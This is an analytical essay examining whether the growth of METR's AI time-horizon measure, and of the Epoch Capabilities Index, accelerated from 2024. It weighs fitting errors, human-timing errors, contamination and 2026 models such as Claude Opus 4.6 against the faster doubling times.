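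Having few tasks makes a horizon noisy, but the error is as likely to make it too short as too long. METR's intervals already include this noise. One of the 2025 paper's authors agreed in the comments that the number and choice of tasks were among the method's main limitations.

A bias does appear once a model gets close to the longest tasks in the suite, which in TH1.1 are no longer than 30 hours. METR's Alexander Barry explained the mechanism in the March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. Capable models occasionally fail trivial tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no chance of happening, so even a few of them make the fitted curve flatter. A mid-range model also fails many longer tasks, which keeps the far end of the curve in place. A model that solves most of the long tasks has too few of those failures to do this, so the flatter curve crosses 50% at a much longer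 task length.

Barry tested this by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This gave Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a strictly better record than its real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

No other model's horizon fell substantially in that test, which limits what the ceiling can explain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even TH1.1 "nearly saturated", and Lee warned two months later that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact. Both statements were about the newest models. The trend was already steeper in 2024, when models had horizons of 5 to 40 minutes and dozens of tasks were longer than that. If a ceiling bias were producing the speed-up, the trend since 2024 should slow when Claude Opus 4.5, which has the longest horizon in both of METR's fits, is left out. It barely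 slows on TH1, and on TH1.1 it gets faster, at least among the models with published values.

The ceiling is a much bigger problem for 2026 models. METR replaced TH1.1 with TH2 in November, adding tasks that should take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### A fitting mistake and some alternative curves

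Until 3 March 2026, METR's program for fitting the logistic curve contained a mistake that pushed the trend toward a speed-up. The program scored each curve by how well it matched an agent's successes and failures, then subtracted a penalty proportional to β². This favoured small values of β, which mean flat curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called "regularization", deliberately to keep a curve from fitting noise, but here it served no purpose.

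A curve that is too flat still has to match the model's overall success rate, so it pivots around the tasks in the middle of the suite. By flattening the curves, the penalty moved models' 50% points away from the middle, which overstated the horizons of strong models, most of them recent, and understated those of weak ones. When METR removed the penalty, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, and earlier models' horizons changed less.

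METR published the 89-day doubling time before it made the correction. If the measured horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all fell by the full 20%, the growth rate since 2024 would drop from 4.1 to about 3.9 doublings a year, and the doubling time would rise to 95 days. The mistake accounts for at most a tenth of the increase in the growth rate.

The logistic curve is also a choice, and shash42 argued that it made the exponential trend almost inevitable, because any new model that solved one more task would land on the trend line. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that a deliberately crude straight-line fit still gave exponential growth. Another commenter had estimated horizons with local regression, which uses only tasks near the length in question and assumes no overall shape. This gave wider intervals but a similar trend. Neither the employee nor the commenter checked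 whether growth still sped up in 2024.

Barry tried a longer list of alternatives. Some used curves with thicker tails, which allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, on the idea that people also sometimes fail trivial tasks. Another gave all AI models the same β. For recent models, the alternatives mostly shortened the 50% horizon, by up to 35%. They lengthened the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

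The version with a common β deserves the most attention because it best predicted results on task families that Barry had left out of the fit. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over eight hours, compared with twelve on METR's standard curve. Since the effect is largest for the models closest to the ceiling, the standard curve probably makes the most recent part of the trend somewhat too steep.

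A commenter on shash42's post came to a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.5. He compared its success rates within each band of task lengths with those of earlier Claude models and judged it one or two months ahead of the trend, while its fitted horizon was four and a half months ahead. At the old growth rate, the difference is a little under half a doubling.

### Errors in the human times

The human times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1 have measured human times, compared with 6 of 14 in TH1. A researcher estimated the rest, sometimes with an expert's help.

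Barry compared the estimates with later measurements of the same tasks. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Individual human attempts were only slightly better, with 80% within a factor of three, though averaging several attempts reduces the error.

Random errors of this kind still produce a systematic error among the longest tasks. A task recorded as taking 20 hours may really take 20, or it may take 10 and have been overestimated. Overestimates are especially common among the longest recorded times, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's data suggest. A model that solves them then gets a horizon that is too long.

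Barry tried to measure the effect in two ways. The simpler one treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which shortened recent horizons by 10 to 15%. The other, SIMEX (short for "simulation and extrapolation"), adds more random error to the human times, records how much the horizons change, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizons without any error. With METR's usual curve, SIMEX cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

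The extrapolation is uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon rose by between 0 and 150%. Overall, he estimates a reduction of about 30% for frontier models, but he couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. In the extrapolation's favour, the different curves agree much better after the correction. METR's curve, the one with a common β and a third alternative all put Claude Opus 4.6 between 6.8 and 7.9 hours.

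On the trend line's logarithmic scale, a 30% cut is only about half a doubling (log₂(0.7) ≈ −0.51). It applies mainly to the last model, because Barry found no substantial effect on horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how cuts of different sizes to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon change METR's trend since 2024.

| Cut to Claude Opus 4.5 | Where the figure comes from | In doublings | Doublings a year since 2024 | Doubling time |
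|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | METR's published fit | 0 | 4.1 | 89 days |
| 15% | Capping tasks at eight hours | 0.2 | 4.0 | 91 days |
| 30% | Barry's estimate for errors in human times | 0.5 | 3.9 | 93 days |
| 35% | The lowest of the alternative curves | 0.6 | 3.9 | 95 days |
| 60% | The most that Barry couldn't rule out | 1.3 | 3.6 | 102 days |

Even the last row, combined with a 20% cut to the horizons of o3 and GPT-5 for the fitting mistake, gives a doubling time of 106 days. Growth is still about twice as fast as it was before 2024.

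Extending the series to Claude Opus 4.6 changes the result little. The newest models have the least reliable horizon estimates, but each estimate has less effect on the growth rate because the series covers a longer period. Cutting the horizons of the last three frontier models up to February 2026 by 30% each would lower the growth rate by about 0.3 doublings a year.

One error in the human times may understate recent growth. METR averages only the successful attempts, and people fail long tasks more often than short ones. ErnestScribbler found that including the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If the correction were 47% for the newest models and 28% for GPT-4o, total growth since 2024 would be about 0.2 doublings larger, or roughly 0.1 doublings a year faster.

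ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test another possible bias, that METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger engineers. They would finish faster than average engineers, so the hard tasks would look too short, and so would the horizons of the models that can do them. True growth would then be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data, since this bias could change the estimated doubling time.

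Critics have also objected to how METR recruits and pays the people it times. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026) points out that most came through the professional networks of METR's staff, that each task had only about three successful attempts, and that METR paid by the hour, so people earned more if they took longer. These are good reasons not to take a horizon of two hours literally, but they affect the slope only if they distort times more on long tasks than on short ones. Hourly pay might well stretch a six-hour task more than a ten-minute one, but METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, which grew with the length of the task, and there is no evidence on which effect was stronger.

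### Leaked answers and training on similar tasks

If a task's solution is on the internet, a model may have memorized it in training. Memorization could steepen the trend, since newer models train on newer data. Witkin checked 35 of the HCAST task families in METR's original suite. Eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public.

By METR's narrower count, 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 have public instructions and solutions. Excluding these tasks changes most horizons by no more than 10%, and a 10% error in Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would change the growth rate since 2024 by only about 0.06 doublings a year.

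Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, because of its results on four RE-Bench problems, which ask the agent to improve a piece of machine-learning code as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 0 to 50% of its attempts at each problem, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and a simple check Barry ran found no sign of memorization. Claude Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other optimization problems, so he thinks the gain is genuine.

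As shash42 pointed out, a company can get better at METR's tasks by training on similar ones, without seeing the tasks themselves. A check on public tasks can't detect this. METR has published a description of what each HCAST task is about, and many of the longer ones involve cybersecurity or machine learning. AI companies train hard on these subjects for commercial reasons unrelated to METR, and OpenAI has said so about its Codex models.

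If companies began to concentrate on these subjects in 2024, horizons would have grown faster on METR's suite while progress elsewhere continued at the old pace. The speed-up would be real, and METR would have measured it correctly, but it would be narrower than it looks on the chart. Researchers couldn't detect this by remeasuring the same tasks, whatever curve they fitted.

### Is every doubling equally hard?

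METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 should then take as much progress as raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks.

They replaced the straight relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with one that can bend. In the simpler of their two versions,

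log( p / (1 − p) ) = a − β · f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time and a is the AI model's ability. The function f converts human time into difficulty and is the same for all AI models. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian estimate its shape from the data, requiring only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer.

The result is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. This bent line predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight one on all 12 measures, and most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of those models, the horizon estimated from the bent line lies outside METR's 95% interval.

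If difficulty rises very little with human time over some range of task lengths, steady progress in ability can produce a sudden jump in the horizon. Suppose ability rises by 2 units a year and each doubling of human time normally adds 1 unit of difficulty. The horizon then doubles twice a year, and the four doublings from 2 to 30 minutes take about two years. If each doubling in that range instead adds only a tenth of a unit, the best model crosses the range in a little over two months, although ability is rising no faster. After that, the horizon goes back to doubling twice a year.

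The dates fit this explanation closely. On TH1.1, the frontier horizon rose from 5 minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 40 minutes with o1 in December. It therefore crossed most of the flat range in the first seven months of the supposed acceleration.

But this explanation applies to horizons calculated with the bent curve, which METR doesn't use. METR fits a straight line, which leaves out the flat stretch, and bases each model's horizon on its results on tasks of every length. To see what METR's horizons measure, Nguyen and Fithian compared them with their own ability scores, which aren't in minutes. After they shifted and stretched the scores to match the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's horizons match these scores better than they match Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons.

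Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth or test for a break in it, so any conclusion about the speed-up has to be inferred from their work, though fairly directly. Shifting and stretching a scale can't create or remove a bend, so if the logarithms of METR's horizons bend upwards in 2024, the ability scores must bend at almost the same place. The flat stretch therefore affects what the minutes mean, but it probably didn't cause the speed-up in METR's published figures.

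Because the models cover such a wide range, there could still be small local differences despite an R² of 0.996. The typical gap is about 6% of the models' spread (the standard deviation). If that spread is three doublings, the gap is about a fifth of a doubling, and an error of that size for GPT-4o would change the growth rate since 2024 by less than 0.1 doublings a year.

The ability scores are also partly arbitrary. An equal step on their scale is an equal change in the logarithm of the odds of success, which is convenient for statisticians but isn't a natural unit of capability. On a scale of plain percentages, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 66%, 70% and 75% on METR's tasks, which doesn't look like an explosion. Choosing a different vertical scale can straighten or bend any rising curve. A claim that progress accelerated therefore always depends on the scale, and it is more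 convincing if progress on scales built from other tasks speeds up at the same time.

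## Did other measures of AI progress speed up at the same time?

One broad measure of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), also began rising faster in 2024. It doesn't use METR's task suites or any human completion times, so errors in those can't have caused its speed-up. Most narrower measures have few or no results from before 2024, so they can't show whether progress sped up then.

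### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The index turns scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number per AI model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and uses an S-shaped curve much like METR's:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together gives a C for every model and a D for every benchmark, even though no model has taken every test. This step doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capability to grow steadily.

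The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. Epoch AI fitted a line whose slope changes once to those 17 models, tried 5,000 dates for the change, and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

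Resampling the models gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for that ratio. The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

The evidence for the hinge is about as strong as the evidence for a break in METR's TH1 horizons. Epoch AI's published AIC scores (43.6 with the hinge, 48.8 without) imply that the hinge cuts the squared error by about 42%. If the hinge's date had been fixed in advance, the p-value would be about 0.007. The simple correction for searching about a dozen dates raises it to about 0.08, which is borderline.

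The next table compares the speed-ups that Epoch AI's researchers have estimated.

| Measure | Break | Growth before | Growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, models from December 2021 on | April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| *Rosetta Stone* score, models from 2023 on | April 2024 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| *Rosetta Stone* score, older models included | mid-2024 | not given | not given | about 1.7 |
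| METR's horizons | October 2024 | not given | not given | 1.4 |

The first three rows are versions of one measurement and don't confirm each other, because the index uses the paper's method and largely the same benchmark results.

The last row stands out because Epoch AI found a later and much smaller break in METR's horizons than METR's own figures suggest. This may be partly because Epoch AI's table lists GPT-2 under November 2019, when OpenAI released the largest version, while METR's trend starts in February 2019. Moving GPT-2 to the later date raises the growth rate before 2024 from 1.7 doublings a year to almost 2. If growth then sped up by 40%, it reached about 2.7 doublings a year, close to the 2.8 that a line through the TH1 horizons gives. So the two analyses roughly agree on the growth rate after the break but disagree on the rate before it.

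### Can the method detect an acceleration?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its method on artificial data, where the right answer is known:

1. Simulate several hundred models over ten years, with capability rising at a steady rate and then, from a chosen date, at a multiple of that rate. Add random noise.
2. Simulate 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises steadily throughout.
3. Give each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and discard scores near 0 or 100%.
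4. Estimate capabilities from the scores alone, fit a line with one hinge to the best models, and report an acceleration if the later slope is more than a set multiple of the earlier one.

When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate two to three months after it began. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the standard level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

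The paper reports how soon the method found an acceleration, but not what share of real accelerations it found. When growth was steady, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6 at the average rate. The researchers call their approach ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

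On the real data, the method didn't flag an acceleration. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, and the threshold was 2. The shortfall means very little, because the threshold is a round number and the uncertainty in the estimate is far larger than 0.05. A threshold of 2 is also poorly suited to detecting a doubling, because if growth exactly doubled and the estimates scattered evenly around the true value, about half of them would fall below 2.

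The paper also provides a way to compare its slopes with METR's. Across the models that both measured, capability predicts the logarithm of the horizon fairly well (an R² of 0.85), with

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

A rise of 0.352 units a year then corresponds to 1.9 doublings of the horizon a year, and a rise of 0.689 units to 3.7 doublings. The doubling time falls from 195 days to about 100, compared with METR's headline figures of 196 and 89 days.

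The growth rates are close to METR's partly because the researchers chose 3.69 and 4.58 to match METR's horizons. But these constants multiply both slopes equally and can't create a bend, so the ratio of 1.95 comes from the benchmark scores.

All of these fits assume a single break. Epoch AI notes on its page about the index that real accelerations might be more continuous, and that analyzing those would require other methods.

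### Reasoning models and the others

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, models without written reasoning should have kept improving at the old pace. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the two groups using its data of 1 September 2026. The best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first ones came out in September 2024. The best score among other models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The trends are based on 13 and 10 record-setting models, respectively.

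The line for reasoning models also starts higher, at 4.7 points above the other line in mid-September 2024. That gap equals about nine months of growth at the slower rate.

But growth among non-reasoning models sped up too, starting several months before the first reasoning model and continuing after it. GPT-4 scored 126.2 points in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024, a rise of 1.4 points in 13 months. By the release of GPT-4.5, less than 11 months later, the best score among non-reasoning models had risen by another 10 points, or about 11 points a year.

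This is stronger evidence than METR's horizons that reasoning wasn't the only cause. In METR's data, the early speed-up depends heavily on GPT-4o's unusually short horizon. The index scores climb through GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three Gemini models and GPT-4.5, so no single low score can account for the rise. Better data and more reinforcement learning could have helped both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The later non-reasoning models may also have been trained on the output of reasoning models, in which case their progress in late 2024 isn't fully separate from that of reasoning models.

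### Horizons for other kinds of work

In a July 2025 study, METR examined whether its software tasks were unusual. It ran almost no new tests. It took nine existing benchmarks with public scores, measured or estimated how long people need to answer the questions, and used the scores and times to calculate horizons.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. For these, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on its own tasks, then calculated the horizon that would produce the published score. When tested on METR's own tasks, this method gave horizons within a factor of two of those from its standard method, and usually within 25%.

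| Kind of work | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |

Every benchmark in the first row doubled every two to six months, or two to six times a year, which is faster than METR's old rate of 1.7 doublings a year. METR's recent rate is therefore unlikely to be specific to its own tasks. Self-driving, at 0.6 doublings a year, shows that fast growth isn't universal, though Tesla's software is a very different kind of system from a language model.

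The study provides much less evidence about whether growth changed in 2024. METR found steady or slightly steepening exponential growth in every series and no clear slowdown, but it didn't test any of them for a break. Several are too short for such a test. For example, the results for LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, begin with Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in March 2024.

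Missing early models can also distort the estimated growth rate. METR had two sets of results for problems in the style of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. The horizon grew faster in the less complete set, and METR thinks this was because that set lacked models from early 2024.

The choice of benchmarks may also favour fast growth. METR points out that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on with reinforcement learning. Researchers may also prefer to write tests for subjects where they expect progress soon. A horizon also makes no sense for some kinds of work. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gradual decline would put the model's horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video, so METR left video out of the comparison.

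### OpenAI's data on its own research tasks

The sharpest disagreement comes from tasks done as real work rather than designed as tests. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI models' monthly success rates on tasks of different lengths inside the company, covering January to July. In November, it published a longer series using a revised method. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents real work.

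Naam puts the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks at about 16 minutes, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. For similar data from Google, he gets about nine minutes. He also predicts the horizons from ECI scores, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The predictions are 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google.

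Much of that gap could arise because METR times people who are new to the work, while the lengths in OpenAI's data may reflect the pace of its own researchers. If so, adjusting for the 5- to 18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found between newcomers and maintainers would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to a factor of about 2 to 7. A gap of any size wouldn't affect the growth rate if it stayed constant.

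Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening. This is a fair reason to doubt that recent benchmark gains carry over fully to research work.

However, the data begin in January 2026, so they aren't evidence against a speed-up in 2024 and can't show whether real research tasks got longer more slowly in 2023 than in 2025. The set of tasks also isn't fixed. As models improve, researchers may give them harder problems of the same length, which would hold down the success rate. Benchmarks avoid this problem because their tasks stay the same, but they leave out much of the mess of real work.

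The published response to Naam mostly concerns his earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), in which he argues that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, called the case cogent but said it rests on many assumptions, and he remained agnostic. Naam wrote that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

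### Why the agreement is weaker than it looks

The ECI and METR's horizon trend are partly based on the same models. In Epoch AI's data, eleven models set a record between the break in April 2024 and the end of 2025. Four of them (GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5) are also among METR's nine, and another three (o1-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro) are closely related to those four. Eight of the eleven come from OpenAI, so an unusually good run by OpenAI would steepen both trends. The other three come from Google DeepMind, which has no model in METR's trend for those years. The ECI therefore adds some independent evidence, but less than it would if the two trends had no models in common.

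The tests are also weighted towards similar kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly software, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its benchmarks probably favour mathematics and reasoning. A speed-up confined to work that a computer can check would therefore appear in both sets of results. Even so, not all tests of such work show a speed-up. Epoch AI's April 2026 study found none on WeirdML.

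Companies might also have tuned their models to well-known benchmarks. *Rosetta Stone* checked this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks that companies ignore. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But the check used only benchmarks from 2024 onward, so it can't show whether tuning increased in 2024.

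A less obvious problem is that the tests changed at the time of the break. The paper lists 39 benchmarks with their release dates. Seventeen came out by November 2023, and the other 22 after 8 April 2024, starting three days later. Scores on the old and new tests can be compared only through models tested on both. If the fit exaggerates the differences between models on the newer tests, growth after April 2024 will look faster than it was.

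When the researchers left out benchmarks at random, growth over the whole period stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the trials. This shows that the average slope is fairly robust, but it doesn't establish whether the bend is too.

*General capability* makes a broader version of this objection and uses the 2024 acceleration as an example. People write benchmarks in response to what current models can do, so the benchmarks aren't independent of the models they measure. The essay also compares the index's units to IQ points, whose size depends on the assumptions of the fit, whereas METR's unit, minutes of human work, is at least defined independently of the fit.

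The last weakness is the shortage of data from before 2024. A series that starts in 2023 has only 15 months of data before an April 2024 break, and Epoch AI's longer series shows that progress was unusually slow for most of those months.

| Period | Best score on the index | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 104.0 to 125.8 | 17 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 125.8 to 127.3 | 1.4 |
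| GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 127.3 to 154.0 | 17 |

On these figures, growth after April 2024 was no faster than growth before GPT-4. The slow rate of 8.3 points a year averages a fast period with a year of almost no growth.

The early scores are very uncertain, with intervals 18 to 33 points wide for the four record-setting models before GPT-4. Starting from GLaM, a Google model that beat Gopher's score five days later, lowers the first rate from 17 to 13. The size of the speed-up is just as sensitive to the choice of early models. If the break stays at April 2024, dropping the three earliest models lowers the growth rate before the break to about 4.5 points a year and raises the ratio from 1.85 to about 3.6.

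METR's horizons show a hint of the same pattern. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 36 seconds and the first GPT-4 had one of 5.4 minutes, a gain of 3.2 doublings. In Epoch AI's index, GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, a year before GPT-4, so the horizon grew about as fast in that year as it did in 2024 and 2025. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the horizon averaged only 1.8 doublings a year over the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But if progress comes in bursts, with one before GPT-4 and a lull after it, growth in both measures would speed up in 2024 when the lull ended, even if the long-run pace hadn't changed.

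## Have the models released in 2026 kept to the faster rate?

The models released in 2026 are a fairer test of the speed-up than earlier ones, because METR published its faster doubling times before it had measured the 2026 models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, was the first of these to set a record. METR estimates its horizon at about 12 hours.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1, came out on 24 February 2025, 346 days before Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(346/T) over that period. The table shows the predicted horizon for Opus 4.6 under four of METR's doubling times.

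| Doubling time | Models in the fit | Published | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019 to early 2025 | March 2025 | 3.1 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 to November 2025 | January 2026 | 6.2 hours |
| 104 days | 2024 only | March 2025 | 10.0 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to November 2025 | January 2026 | 14.8 hours |

The measured 12 hours falls between the last two predictions. It corresponds to 3.6 doublings in 346 days, or one every 97 days.

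METR fitted the two rates from January 2026 to models up to Claude Opus 4.5, so they already reflect all but the last 73 of the 346 days and aren't true forecasts of this growth. The two rates from March 2025 provide a stricter test because they use no models later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR trusted the slower of these two more at the time, but the faster one came much closer to the observed growth.

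The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, however. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, published this two days after METR corrected its fitting mistake, and the interval is for the corrected estimate. The newsletter Natural 20 quotes what appears to be the original estimate, 14.5 hours with an upper limit of 98 hours. Lee quotes a comment by METR's David Rein stressing how noisy the estimate is.

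If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was exactly 60 minutes, the interval for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of 57 to 144 days, which is shorter than the old doubling time of 212 days. The old doubling time fits only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was near the top of its interval (106 minutes) and Opus 4.6's was near the bottom of its interval.

### How much depends on the choice of models

The result depends on which record-setting model the calculation starts from. The next table uses the TH1.1 horizons that METR published in January 2026, and all horizons are in hours.

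| Starting model | Its horizon | Days to Opus 4.6 | Predicted at 212 days | Predicted at 131 days | Predicted at 89 days | Doubling time implied by 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 346 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 14.8 | 97 days |
| o3 | 2.0 | 295 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 115 days |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 182 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 14.7 | 104 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 73 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 62 days |

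Whichever model we start from, Opus 4.6 did better than the old rate predicts. But we can't tell the rates apart using the last row, which covers only the period after the January fits, because its three predictions all fall within the interval for Opus 4.6 and differ by less than half a doubling.

The result also depends on which model the comparison ends with. According to Lee, the previous leader was GPT-5.2, which came out two months before Opus 4.6 and had a horizon half as long. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling time of 131 days predicts a horizon of 4.6 hours for GPT-5.2, and a doubling time of 89 days predicts 9.6 hours. GPT-5.2's measured horizon of about 6 hours is closer to the slower rate's prediction, whereas Opus 4.6's is closer to the faster rate's.

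A line fitted to many models depends less on such choices. Five models released since 2024 have published TH1.1 horizons, and a line through them reaches 13 hours on the release date of Opus 4.6. It reaches 10 hours if METR's correction cut the horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by the full 20%. A line through all eleven frontier models since 2023 reaches 6.7 hours, or 5.5 with the same cut. (This fit uses TH1 values for the four models without published TH1.1 horizons and gives METR's doubling time of 131 days.)

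Opus 4.6 is therefore almost exactly on the trend line from 2024 on and about one doubling above the line from 2023 on. This difference isn't enough to choose between the two lines. METR's Alexander Barry found that allowing for errors in the human times could reduce the model's horizon to 7.6 hours, which would put it between them.

The trend from before 2024 fits much worse. If the horizon had kept doubling every 216 days from 8.5 minutes on TH1 in November 2023, it would have reached only two hours by February 2026, well below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. This rules out the old trend line but not a return to the old growth rate, because a one-off jump during 2024 or 2025 would also have put every later model above the line.

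In October 2026, *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, which matches Metavert's figure. The paper studies whether AI agents will lead companies to build software instead of buying it, and uses METR's horizons to measure what agents can do.

Two opposing changes could explain why the doubling time stayed so close to January's 131 days. On the eleven-model line, cutting the horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 20% lengthens the doubling time to about 138 days. Adding GPT-5.2 at 6 hours and Opus 4.6 at 12 hours then shortens it to about 128. The same changes to the five-model line from 2024 on take its doubling time from 90 days to 96 and then to 95. Up to February 2026, the new models were consistent with both of the faster rates.

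### A forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra published a forecast on 14 January 2026, before METR measured Opus 4.6. She expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised her estimate because growth might have sped up.

By 5 March she thought this forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, if METR could still measure such a horizon. Starting from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, her first forecast implies a doubling time of roughly 180 days, and her second implies at most 93 days. In less than two months, she had moved from close to the old rate to about the fastest rate METR had reported.

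Cotra based the change on other evidence as well as the 12-hour estimate. METR's suite contained 19 software engineering tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. She also mentions agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. She thinks agents already had horizons above 100 hours on tasks specified as precisely as these.

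Cotra doubts that the horizon will remain meaningful at such lengths. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several programmers, but they routinely divide a month-long project into parts. If very long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply without a comparable improvement in ability.

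She doesn't expect this to work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. Her colleague Tom has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, rather than the time one person would need. If long tasks do get easier to divide, a short doubling time for horizons above 100 hours is weaker evidence of faster progress than the same doubling time was in 2024, when horizons were measured in minutes.

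### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026. It put the horizon at "at least 16 hours" and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1.

A lower bound on a model's horizon gives only a minimum for the growth rate. Doubling times of 212, 131 and 89 days predict horizons of 14.6, 16.5 and 19.1 hours two months after Opus 4.6. "At least 16 hours" is compatible with the two faster rates and only slightly above the 14.6 hours predicted by the slowest.

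If the projection starts from Claude Opus 4.5 instead, the same rates give about 8, 11 and 15 hours. That comparison favours the fastest rate and counts against a one-off jump followed by growth at the old pace. But 8 and 16 hours are one doubling apart, and an error of that size is quite possible near the limit of what the suite can measure.

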